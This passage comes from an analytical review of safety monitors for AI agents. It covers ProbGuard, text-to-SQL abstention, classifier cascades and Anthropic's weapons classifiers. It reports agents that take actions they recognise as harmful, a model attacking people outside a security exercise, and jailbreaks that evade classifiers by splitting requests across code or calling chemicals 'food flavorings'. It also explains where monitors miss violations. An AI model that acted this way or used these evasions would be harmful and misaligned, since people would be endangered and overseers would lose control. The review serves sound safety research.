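| Not stopping at a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Not stopping at a red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Not stopping at a red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
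| Not yielding in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The abstract reports up to 15.84 seconds of warning with no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds at stricter thresholds. The second figure means little because the monitor also flagged every safe run at that threshold, and a monitor that flags every run can give long warnings without telling safe runs from unsafe ones.

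At the threshold that gave no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The shortest lead time was 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needs to compute one estimate. At this threshold, the monitor also acts only when it estimates the risk of a violation to be above 70 percent, while the cost-based rule from earlier would have it act at 5 percent.

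Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report that their monitor, ProbGuard, warns earlier than REDriver, an existing monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. But with ProbGuard at its 30 percent threshold and REDriver at its strictest setting, ProbGuard warned earlier in two scenarios, later in three, and at the same time in two. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it is unclear which settings make a fair comparison.

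The paper calls the probabilities well calibrated but doesn't compare them with observed frequencies. If they were calibrated, at least half of the runs in which the estimated risk passed 50 percent should have ended in a violation. The paper doesn't report what share of those runs did.

### Re-prompting or halting

The household tests used an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small model now well behind the best models, on simulated tasks from a safety benchmark. When the estimated probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or re-prompted it. To re-prompt it, the monitor added a warning to the agent's prompt with the rule, the current state and the risky transition, and the agent then chose what to do.

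| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Re-prompting reduced unsafe runs by 65.37 percent and kept 80.4 percent of the original task completion. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe runs by 93.60 percent, but agents completed only about a tenth of the tasks. Without a monitor, the unsafe-run and completion rates add up to 100 percent, so a run apparently counted as completed only if it stayed safe. In that case, the strictest halting rule stopped about five in six of the runs that would have completed the task safely.

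The best choice depends on how bad an unsafe run is compared with an unfinished task. If an unfinished task has a loss of 1 and an unsafe run a loss of C, the average loss is about 0.14C + 0.38 with re-prompting and 0.03C + 0.87 with the strictest halting. Not using the agent at all has a loss of 1. Re-prompting is the best option in the table when C is between about 1.4 and 4.1. Halting is best only between there and a C of 5, above which it is better not to give the agent these tasks. The losses used earlier, 100 for a violation and 5 for an abstention, correspond to a C of 20, well above that limit. On a benchmark with less dangerous tasks, halting could be worth using over a much wider range of C.

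The monitor also learned each task's chain from 30 runs of that task, with the model's temperature set to zero. Runs of one task at that setting are probably very similar, which makes prediction easier. An operator who gave the agent a new kind of task would first have to record enough runs of it, including unsafe ones.

### When the type of task is enough

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their own Markov-chain monitor on agents that work with files, commands and email. They ran Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated tasks. The monitor uses a separate chain for each of four task types. Each chain's states record the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 11.8 percent of safe runs. A Claude Haiku model that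 assessed each step in isolation caught 52.6 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2 percent of safe runs.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the chain improves detection, because the type of task alone predicts violations about as well. The agent broke the rules in all 100 communication runs and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of 157 runs on system administration and debugging. Flagging every communication and data-handling run before the agent took its first step would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97 percent) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 percent).

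The violation rates are also uncertain because the labels depend on which tools the agent used. If the agent read sensitive data and then sent an email, the run could count as a violation even if the email contained none of that data.

A statistical test rejected the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. Using the last three states instead of one raised the accuracy of predicting the next state from 75.3 to 83.6 percent. A monitor that used two states detected the same number of violations as the original, perhaps because the type of task already provided most of the predictive information.

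A language model can also serve as the monitor, so that nobody has to define states. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this with 1,000 short scenarios, half of which end in an unethical act. The monitor sees only the steps before that act, each of which looks acceptable on its own. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of 0.815, compared with 0.907 for human annotators. Flagging every scenario would score 0.667. Scores fell when the monitors saw fewer steps. In a test where only 8 percent of scenarios were unethical, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged none of the ethical scenarios but missed 31 percent of the unethical ones. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14 percent, but about two thirds of its flags were wrong. A language model wrote all the scenarios, so real misconduct by agents may be easier or harder to predict.

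### Agents that recognize a risk and take it anyway

Re-prompting relies on the agent acting on a risk once it knows about it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 328 cases from simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky. They gave each model every case in three forms.

- Given a general description of the situation and the action, the models recognized the risk at least 98 percent of the time.
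- Given the record of the actual run, they recognized it 60 to 88 percent of the time.
- Placed in the agent's position just before the risky action, they acted safely only 5 to 26 percent of the time.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two tests. The researchers also picked cases where agents had already acted badly, which makes a low score on the third test more likely.

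The researchers then added a risk verifier, which is the same model in a separate role. Before each action, the model rewrites the run so far as a general description, because it recognizes risks better in that form. It then judges the proposed action, and if it finds a risk, the agent must propose another. Averaged over eight models, the share of safe results rose from 14.0 to 69.3 percent. The paper's headline figure of 55.3 percent is the difference between these shares in percentage points.

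Without the verifier, safety instructions in the prompt raised the average to 45.3 percent, which is more than half of the gain. The verifier helped weaker models most. GPT-4o mini rose from 26.8 percent with instructions to 71.6 percent with the verifier, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 69.2 to 78.1 percent. Helpfulness scores changed little for most models. One round of criticism gave most of the benefit, but the verifier needs extra model calls for every action unless a monitor that uses less compute decides when to run it.

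Newer models show the same gap in a test that includes harmless cases. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office tasks in which the danger appears only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another says that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Open-weight and flagship models such as Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 completed the harmful action in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, general-purpose models completed it in only 1.1 to 22.0 percent. Reasoning models often wrote down the conflict but still confirmed the booking.

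The Claude and GPT models tested completed the harmful action in at most 3.6 percent of runs. In three of their five configurations, this was partly because they also left much of the harmless work undone. But GPT-6.1-sol at low reasoning effort had a harm rate of 3.6 percent and a completion rate of 83.6 percent on the harmless versions, so an agent can have a low harm rate and still do most of the harmless work.

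Even a very capable model can act against its own stated judgment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed a security test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked people outside the exercise. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Changing the internal signals that control a model's safety judgment strongly changed what it judged unsafe but affected its preferred action much less.

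### Advice, blocking and the value of the prediction

If agents don't reliably act on what they know, blocking an action should work better than giving advice. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested both approaches on four current models. In both, a language model predicted the consequences of a proposed action. In the advisory version, the agent could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the blocking version, a gate checked actions before they ran and sent risky ones back for revision.

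On digital office tasks, blocking raised the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, while advice changed them by −3.4 to +2.6 points. Agents asked for advice in only 25 to 47 percent of runs. They usually changed their action afterward, but the new action was rarely safer. Blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agent without predictions and lowered task completion for three of the four models. On household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.7 Flash completed safely from 20 to 33 percent, but lowered the share slightly for two of the other models and more clearly for GLM-5.3-Flash.

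The researchers also tried replacing the predictions with irrelevant text and reversing them. With Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks, irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Reversed predictions gave a safety score of 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. An interruption can therefore make an agent more cautious even when the prediction is wrong or irrelevant.

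With the household agent, re-prompting by ProbGuard reduced unsafe runs by 65.37 percent compared with using no monitor. Some of this reduction may come from the reminder itself, since Tang and colleagues found that general safety instructions can have a large effect without any risk estimate. An experiment that sent the same number of warnings at random steps could show how much the estimated probability adds.

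## Asking the user when a database query is likely to go wrong

Warning or blocking a model can't give it a fact that only the user knows. Models often lack such facts in text-to-SQL, the task of translating an everyday question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BIRD, a benchmark built on realistic databases. A user asks which race had the fastest first lap. The answer could be the race's name, stored in one table, or its identification number, stored in another. Both are reasonable, but the benchmark accepts only one.

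Before writing a query, the model lists the tables and columns it needs, a step called schema linking. A wrong name in this list usually makes the query wrong. In a test by Chen and colleagues, a fine-tuned model got 64.52 percent of queries right when given the whole database schema and 72.4 percent when given only the correct tables and columns. Their system, RTS, checks for errors while the model is writing the list, so it can ask the user before the model writes any SQL.

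### Finding the token where the list goes wrong

Fine-tuning a model for schema linking makes it overconfident, so a low token probability is not a useful warning sign. In tests on BIRD, the model gave probabilities close to 1 to both right and wrong tokens, so no threshold could separate them.

Chen and colleagues instead trained detectors to find branching points, where a token first departs from the correct list. If the correct list is "races, drivers" and the model writes "races, lapTimes", the branching point is the first token of "lapTimes". To find any later errors, they replaced the wrong token with the right one and let the model continue. More than 90 percent of the faulty lists had only one or two branching points, so one or two corrections would usually repair the list.

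The method works as follows.

1. Run the model on questions with known correct lists. For each token, save the activations from every layer and record whether the token is a branching point.
2. Train a small neural network on each layer's activations to estimate the probability of a branching point. Keep the five networks that rank tokens best.
3. Use conformal calibration to turn each network's output into a set of possible labels, which can contain "branching point", "correct" or both.
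4. Put the five sets in random order and go through them one by one. Keep a label only if, at every stage, at least half of the sets so far contain it. Flag the token if "branching point" survives.
5. After a flag, let the model finish the name it is writing, so that the system knows which table or column is in doubt.

The system can then stop without writing a query, ask the user to confirm the name, offer a list of candidates, or ask a second model whether the name is relevant. If the user rejects the name, the system asks for the right one and the model continues from there.

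On BIRD, the individual detectors had an average AUROC of about 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the earlier probes that predicted format errors from the prompt alone. The detectors' task is easier because each examines a single choice as the model makes it.

### What the guarantee covers

At an error level α of 10 percent, each layer's set contains the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. The combined set can lose the correct label only if at least half of the sets examined so far lack it. On average, at most 10 percent of the sets lack it, so this can happen at most 20 percent of the time:

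P(the combined set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − 2α = 80 percent

The guarantee is an average over all tokens, most of which are correct, so it is much narrower than the guarantee on schema-linking accuracy that Chen and colleagues describe. If 1 token in 100 is a branching point, a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee without catching any errors. In tests on BIRD, the share of branching points caught stayed above the theoretical level at every error level tried, but the theorem does not imply this result. To guarantee a detection rate, an operator would have to calibrate only on known branching points.

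The guarantee also doesn't cover a whole list. If each token in a list of ten can have the wrong label 20 percent of the time, every list could contain a mistake without breaking the guarantee. It doesn't cover the final query either, because a query can use the right columns and still filter or combine them wrongly. The guarantee can also fail under distribution shift, which the paper excludes from its scope.

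An earlier system, described in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), had a guarantee for whole tasks. It used conformal calibration to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. For example, the robot might be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. Its language model writes four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each option a probability. The robot keeps every option above a threshold set by calibration. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the person for help.

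Ren and colleagues scored each multi-step calibration task by the lowest probability that the model gave to any of its correct steps. A threshold set on these scores keeps the correct option at every step in the chosen share of tasks. A similar rule for schema linking would score each faulty list by its hardest branching point to detect.

The robot's guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen steps. The robot may also need help often. In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a real robot arm, it completed 74 percent of the tasks, against a target of 75 percent, but asked for help in 92 percent of the trials. Without help, it completed 38 percent of the tasks.

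### How often the system interrupts

The table shows how RTS performed when listing tables for BIRD questions.

| Response to a flag | Lists completed | Wrong among those | Stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100% | 20.3% | – |
| Always stop | 68.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Stop only if a second model agrees | 86.9% | 9.2% | 2.2% |

Stopping at every flag prevented nearly all the errors, but about 40 percent of the stops were needless. The second model avoided most of the needless stops, but it also let many wrong lists through. By these figures, the second model is worth using only if a wrong list is less than about 2.6 times as bad as no answer. The losses used earlier treat a violation as 20 times as bad as an abstention, so the system should stop at every flag. The second model judged relevance correctly for 92 percent of BIRD tables overall, but it was probably less accurate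 on the flagged ones, which tend to be harder.

When a person answered the system's questions, 3.1 percent of the table lists and 4.0 percent of the column lists were still wrong. The system interrupted the user on 32.6 percent of BIRD questions, and in 42 percent of those cases the model would have been right without help. On Spider, an easier benchmark, it interrupted on 14.6 percent of questions, but 56 percent of those interruptions were needless. Each flagged name needs its own question, so one query can lead to several, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many a user has to answer.

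Asking improved the final queries. With DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, 64.72 percent of the BIRD queries were correct, compared with 55.8 percent for the best earlier method using the same model. Perfect lists of tables and columns would have raised this only to 66.21 percent, so the questions achieved most of the gain available from better schema linking. About a third of the queries were still wrong, and more questions about tables and columns would have fixed few of them.

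These results depend on people answering correctly. Chen and colleagues tested this with ten students who had never used SQL and ten who knew it, on a sample of 100 BIRD questions. With the beginners' answers, 96.2 percent of the table lists and 93.3 percent of the column lists were correct, compared with 98.3 and 95.8 percent with the experts' answers. On the hardest questions, the beginners' accuracy in judging columns fell to 89 percent, partly because the system showed them the schema as database code. *AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that asks multiple-choice questions instead, which may be easier for beginners.

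### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

The students were judging questions that someone else had written, so the study tested whether they could read a schema, not whether users can say what they meant. A user who asks about a race probably knows whether they want its name or its number, but may not know that a column called "T-BIL" holds total bilirubin, a blood measurement. Asking is better than declining when the user can supply the missing information with less trouble than going without an answer would cause. When the user can't supply it, the system needs better documentation, a database expert or a way to decline.

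A flag from RTS doesn't distinguish these cases. In another BIRD example, the schema doesn't make clear whether "EdOps" or "Rtype" stands for the type of education. The user's request is clear, but most users could only guess at the column. The robot's method has the same limitation. At a target of 85 percent on kitchen tasks, the robot needed help 67 percent of the time with Google's PaLM 2-L and 86 percent with OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5. The requests were equally ambiguous, so the extra questions came from the weaker model's own uncertainty.

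One way to distinguish the cases is to sample several answers and find out why they differ. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) proposes asking the user for clarification when the answers reflect different interpretations of the question, and abstaining when they differ because the model is making things up. But models don't identify the reason reliably. They sometimes attributed their own errors to an ambiguity that wasn't there, which could lead a system to ask the user a pointless question.

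*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for this. Its example is the question "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", which has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films. The model lists all the plausible answers and, for each one, writes a more specific question that should have only that answer. It then answers each specific question several times. An answer counts as known if it is the most frequent response to its specific question and reaches a set frequency. The system abstains if no answer is known, gives the answer if only one is known, and asks the user which meaning they intended if several are known.

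In tests with four models on general-knowledge questions, this procedure usually chose the right action more often than prompting the model to choose. But Tang and colleagues define the right action by what the model knows, which can differ from what the user needs. By their rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson", even though the user may have meant the 1967 film. The model could reduce this risk by naming the film in its answer. The check also can't catch a false answer that the model gives consistently.

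### Which questions are worth asking

An ambiguous request may have the same answer under each reading. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a user who asks for total revenue from a table with three completed orders, worth $100 together, and one pending order with no recorded amount. The user might or might not want to include pending orders, but the total is $100 either way because SQL skips missing values when it adds. If the pending order might really be worth $50, the totals could differ, and the assistant should ask.

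The system runs the candidate queries on possible corrected versions of the data. It asks about a choice only if changing that choice alone changes the result, and it stops once every remaining combination gives the same answer. The researchers tested it on 120 sales tasks, each with one uncertain choice about the user's meaning and three about duplicate records. Asking about everything took four questions per task, and 79 percent were irrelevant. The selective versions needed about 0.8 questions per task and were always right, while answering from a single guess was wrong 30 percent of the time. The perfect score follows from the setup, because the correct combination was always among the candidates and the simulated user always told the truth. Each task also took 13 to 16 query runs, which could be slow on a large database.

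A simpler version of this test could remove some of the needless interruptions in RTS. If queries using the different possible tables return the same result, the system can answer without asking. This is safe only when the user wants a single answer from the current data. If the user plans to save the query and run it again later, the system should still ask, because the results may differ once the data changes. In a separate test by Liang and colleagues, 424 of 1,206 pairs of competing queries returned the same result on the original data but different results after the researchers swapped two values in one column.

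*Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) describes a method that asks the user whichever question is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the query. This can waste questions on differences that don't matter to the user. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared methods based on reducing uncertainty with one based on the expected improvement in the answer, using ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the uncertainty-based methods needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions to reach about the same answer quality.

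Their method extends the value calculation described earlier to include acting first and letting the user correct the result. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B where corrections were possible, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The simulated users in these experiments always noticed when an answer missed their intent. A person often can't do this with a database result, because a wrong revenue total can look as plausible as the right one. Asking first is therefore more valuable for database queries than for a task such as choosing a restaurant, where the user can easily see that a suggestion is wrong.

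Questions are also less useful when asked late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks for AI agents and supplied it at different points. On one benchmark of short tasks that required software tools, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40 percent of the time. This rose to 78 percent when they learned the goal after 10 percent of the usual number of steps, but only to 50 percent when they learned it after 30 percent of the steps. Learning it after 70 percent of the steps didn't help. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through the task.

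On a benchmark of software repairs, every type of information tested was better than none even when it arrived after 90 percent of the steps, though the groups were small, at 12 to 31 combinations of model and task. These results don't support, as a general rule, the abstract's claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. They still favor asking during schema linking, before the model has built anything on a wrong table.

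### Whether models ask without a detector

A separate detector would be unnecessary if models asked good questions on their own. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models recognized 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, but no model requested clarification more than about 5 percent of the time when asked to answer them. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because several models also called most of the clear questions ambiguous, and the prompt for the answering task included an instruction to answer. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

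More recent agents ask more often, but not consistently. When Gulati and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking the user, GPT-5.2 used it in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through the task and Claude asked halfway through, which is too late for most questions about the goal. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that coding agents hardly ever refused an unclear instruction. When they stopped, they either asked a question or left the task undone without saying why. One agent asked a question in 63.1 percent of runs at the second-highest level of vagueness about the user's intent, but in only 49.6 percent at the highest.

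More reasoning doesn't seem to solve this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was above the low setting, and its answers did not improve consistently. A detector like the one in RTS doesn't rely on the model to ask, but it needs labelled examples from similar databases and access to the model's activations.

### What questions do to the user

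Every question takes time, and some also make the answer worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that, in software tasks, irrelevant or unusable replies, which the model then has to work around, can offset the benefit of extra questions.

Questions can also make users less careful with the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people on everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two clarifying questions, and the other half got an answer immediately. Everyone saw one answer that met all the stated constraints and two that each broke one. In one case, the user needed the lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. The answer followed their preference but gave a delivery time of two weeks.

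| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Answers with a violation accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because people who answered the questions got answers that matched their preferences. The others got answers based on randomly chosen preferences, so they had more reasons to ask for changes. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph with the violation, acceptance rose from 57 to 66 percent. The share of violations that participants pointed out fell from 38 to 30 percent. Both differences could be due to chance.

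Evidence from within the group that answered questions is stronger. These participants pointed out 37 percent of violations in parts of the answer that the questions had not covered, but only 23 percent in parts that the questions had covered. A match with the user's preferences doesn't easily explain this difference, since the violation was equally visible in both cases. People may assume that the assistant has already dealt with anything it asked about.

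The same could happen with RTS. A user who has just confirmed that a table is correct may check the final number less carefully, although about a third of the queries in the BIRD tests were wrong even with correct tables and columns. The system could reduce this risk by showing, next to the result, which rows the query included and how it combined them.

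## Using a cheap risk score to decide when to run an expensive check

Asking the user or having a large model review the input takes too much time or computation to do every time. Many systems therefore use a cascade, in which they compute a fast score for every input and run a slower, more accurate check only on what the score flags. RTS did this when it used a second model to examine only the table names that its detectors had flagged. A cascade can save far more time and computation in safety monitoring because violations are so rare.

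### What two stages catch and miss

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are violations. The first stage flags 95 percent of the violations and 5 percent of the harmless exchanges. Among the flagged exchanges, the second stage correctly identifies 90 percent of the violations and wrongly classifies 0.1 percent of the harmless ones as violations.

| | Violations | Harmless exchanges | Share that are violations |
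|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| Confirmed by the second stage | 85.5 | 50 | 63% |

The expensive check runs on about 5 percent of the traffic, and the cascade misses 14.5 percent of the violations. If the check ran on all the traffic with the same error rates, it would catch 90 violations but also flag 1,000 harmless exchanges, so only 8 percent of its flags would be right. The cascade misses 4.5 more violations, but it needs only a twentieth of the checks and raises 950 fewer false alarms. Improving the expensive check can't recover the five violations that the first stage misses.

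A flag from the first stage raises the risk only to 0.19 percent. With the losses used earlier (1 for a check, 5 for an abstention and 100 for a released violation), the system should release flagged exchanges unchecked. Running this more accurate check on them becomes the best choice once the loss from a released violation reaches about 600. If that loss exceeds about 21,000, the system should block everything the first stage flags, because the second stage would let too many violations through.

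### When both stages make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the two stages make mistakes independently. Suppose the second stage would miss 10 of the 100 violations if it read everything. The cascade then misses 10 violations in total if the first stage's five misses are among those 10, and 15 if none of them are. Overlap helps slightly here because the system blocks an exchange only when both stages flag it, so a violation that both miss counts once.

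When a system runs both checks on every exchange and blocks any exchange that either one flags, it misses more violations if the checks tend to make the same mistakes. If one check misses 5 percent of violations and the other misses 10 percent, the system misses 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent when their mistakes are independent, but 5 percent when the second check also misses everything the first one misses.

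Shared false alarms are the bigger problem for a cascade. If the second stage ran on every exchange, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. If the two stages make mistakes independently, the first passes on only about 50 of these. If it passes on all 1,000, the share of flags that are correct falls from 63 percent to about 8 percent. This could happen if both stages react to the same words, such as the names of chemicals in a student's question. An operator should therefore measure the second stage's error rates on exchanges that the first stage has flagged, not on general traffic.

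### Probes as the first stage

A probe suits the first stage because it reads activations the model has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which the model's response could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They used training examples written by GPT-4o and tested the probes on six other datasets. The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and needed about a millionth of the computation.

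At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55 percent for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the other monitors could work alone where false alarms affect users. They suggest using probes as a first filter that wrongly flags 20 to 40 percent of conversations. This catches many more of the high-stakes ones, but the language-model monitor would still have to process at least a fifth of the traffic.

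Their cascade ranks all conversations by probe score, sends those closest to the median to a language-model monitor, and averages the two scores. This often gave the same AUROC as the monitor alone with a half to a third of the computation. For example, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did as well when it scored only 40 percent of the conversations as when it scored them all. The cascade did not beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, but it came close with much less computation.

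Selecting cases near the median score worked in these tests because half of the conversations in each dataset were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the two classes. If only 100 conversations in a million were violations, the ones near the median would be ordinary and harmless. A deployed system would need a fixed threshold well above the typical score. The researchers removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets, although these are probably the ones that most need a second check.

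A conversation can be high-stakes without breaking a constraint, so in terms of the cost rule, the probe estimates how bad a mistake would be rather than how likely one is. A system could still use this estimate to check answers at a lower risk when the stakes are high. But single words could cause the probe to make mistakes. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". The probe could also miss prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

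### More computation for unclear cases

A single classifier can also work in stages. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms that multiply activations together:

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the model's activations, averaged over the tokens of the prompt, and each w is a learned weight. The second sum covers pairs of activations, the next covers triples, and the longest version goes up to groups of five. The software first computes the linear part and converts s into a probability that the prompt is harmful. If the probability is below a limit τ or above 1 − τ, it stops. Otherwise, it adds the next term and tests again.

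The researchers trained the terms in the same order, starting with the linear probe and freezing each term's weights before fitting the next, so that the classifier works even if it stops after any given term. When they trained all the terms together, the shortened versions were unreliable. To keep the number of weights manageable, they built each higher term from 64 learned directions instead of giving every combination its own weight.

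They tested the classifier on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| Model | Linear probe | All five terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

In a test on Gemma, stopping early gave nearly the same F1 as always computing all five terms, and on average used only slightly more weights than the linear probe. But the extra terms improve F1 by at most 1.35 points, so computing them gains little. Stopping early also saves little computation, because the full classifier, with roughly 250 times as many weights as the linear probe, is still tiny next to the language model.

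The drop from validation to test data is much larger than the gain from the extra terms. On Gemma, the full classifier scored 98.34 on validation prompts and 88.86 on test prompts. Early stopping can't do much to reduce this drop if the new errors are confident ones. When the linear probe gives a harmful prompt a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the software stops and never computes the terms that might have corrected the error. The same weakness affects any cascade that escalates only uncertain cases.

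### Anthropic's production classifiers

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It added 23 percent to the computation and refused 0.38 percent of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get around a later version by splitting a request across functions in code, or by telling the model to call chemicals "food flavorings". The answer then looked harmless to a classifier that did not also see the prompt.

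They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50 percent more computation, so they put a classifier that used less computation in front of it, and later replaced that first classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations. Paid testers tried to break each system. In the table, an attack is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

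| System | Computation, relative to the first | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

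Computation fell by a factor of 5.4 when the researchers added the small classifier, but a factor of 3 came from switching to a newer, more efficient exchange classifier at the same time. The cascade therefore contributed a factor of about 1.8. The small classifier read all the traffic and passed only about 10 percent to the large one, so although it was about a third of the size, it accounted for 77 percent of the remaining computation. Using the probe as the first stage nearly eliminated that stage's share of the computation, and about 5.5 percent of the traffic went on to the second stage.

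The final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month of scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 2025 system's 0.38 percent, but in their own table the earlier design refused only 0.073 percent, and the final system refused more than the cascade before it. They don't report how many of the refusals were correct. If violations were as rare as in the example above, 100 in a million, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct.

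The attack counts are too small to show that the final system is the hardest to break. If testers found serious attacks on it at the same rate as on the previous cascade, they would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48 percent of the time. Even at the rate for the separate classifiers, this would happen about 12 percent of the time. The company also changed the rewards and questions between rounds. No tester found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions at half the normal detail. Paid testers didn't find one on the previous cascade either, but experts outside the bounty program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

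Automated attacks may now be a harder test than human ones. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers.

The probe also improves the second stage. For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores as

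final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

so a very high probe score can lead to a refusal even if the classifier is doubtful. In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than two classifiers together. The researchers found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than the scores of two classifiers were with each other, so the probe probably makes different mistakes. Attackers can still search for prompts that defeat both, so a low correlation on old attacks doesn't guarantee a low correlation on new ones.

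OpenAI also uses two stages, as Cunningham and colleagues describe, but its first stage looks for a topic. A fast classifier decides whether the content is about biology, for example, and if so, a second classifier that uses more compute judges whether it is dangerous. The first stage should be hard to fool if an attacker can't easily hide the subject, but it also sends harmless content, such as biology homework, to the second stage.

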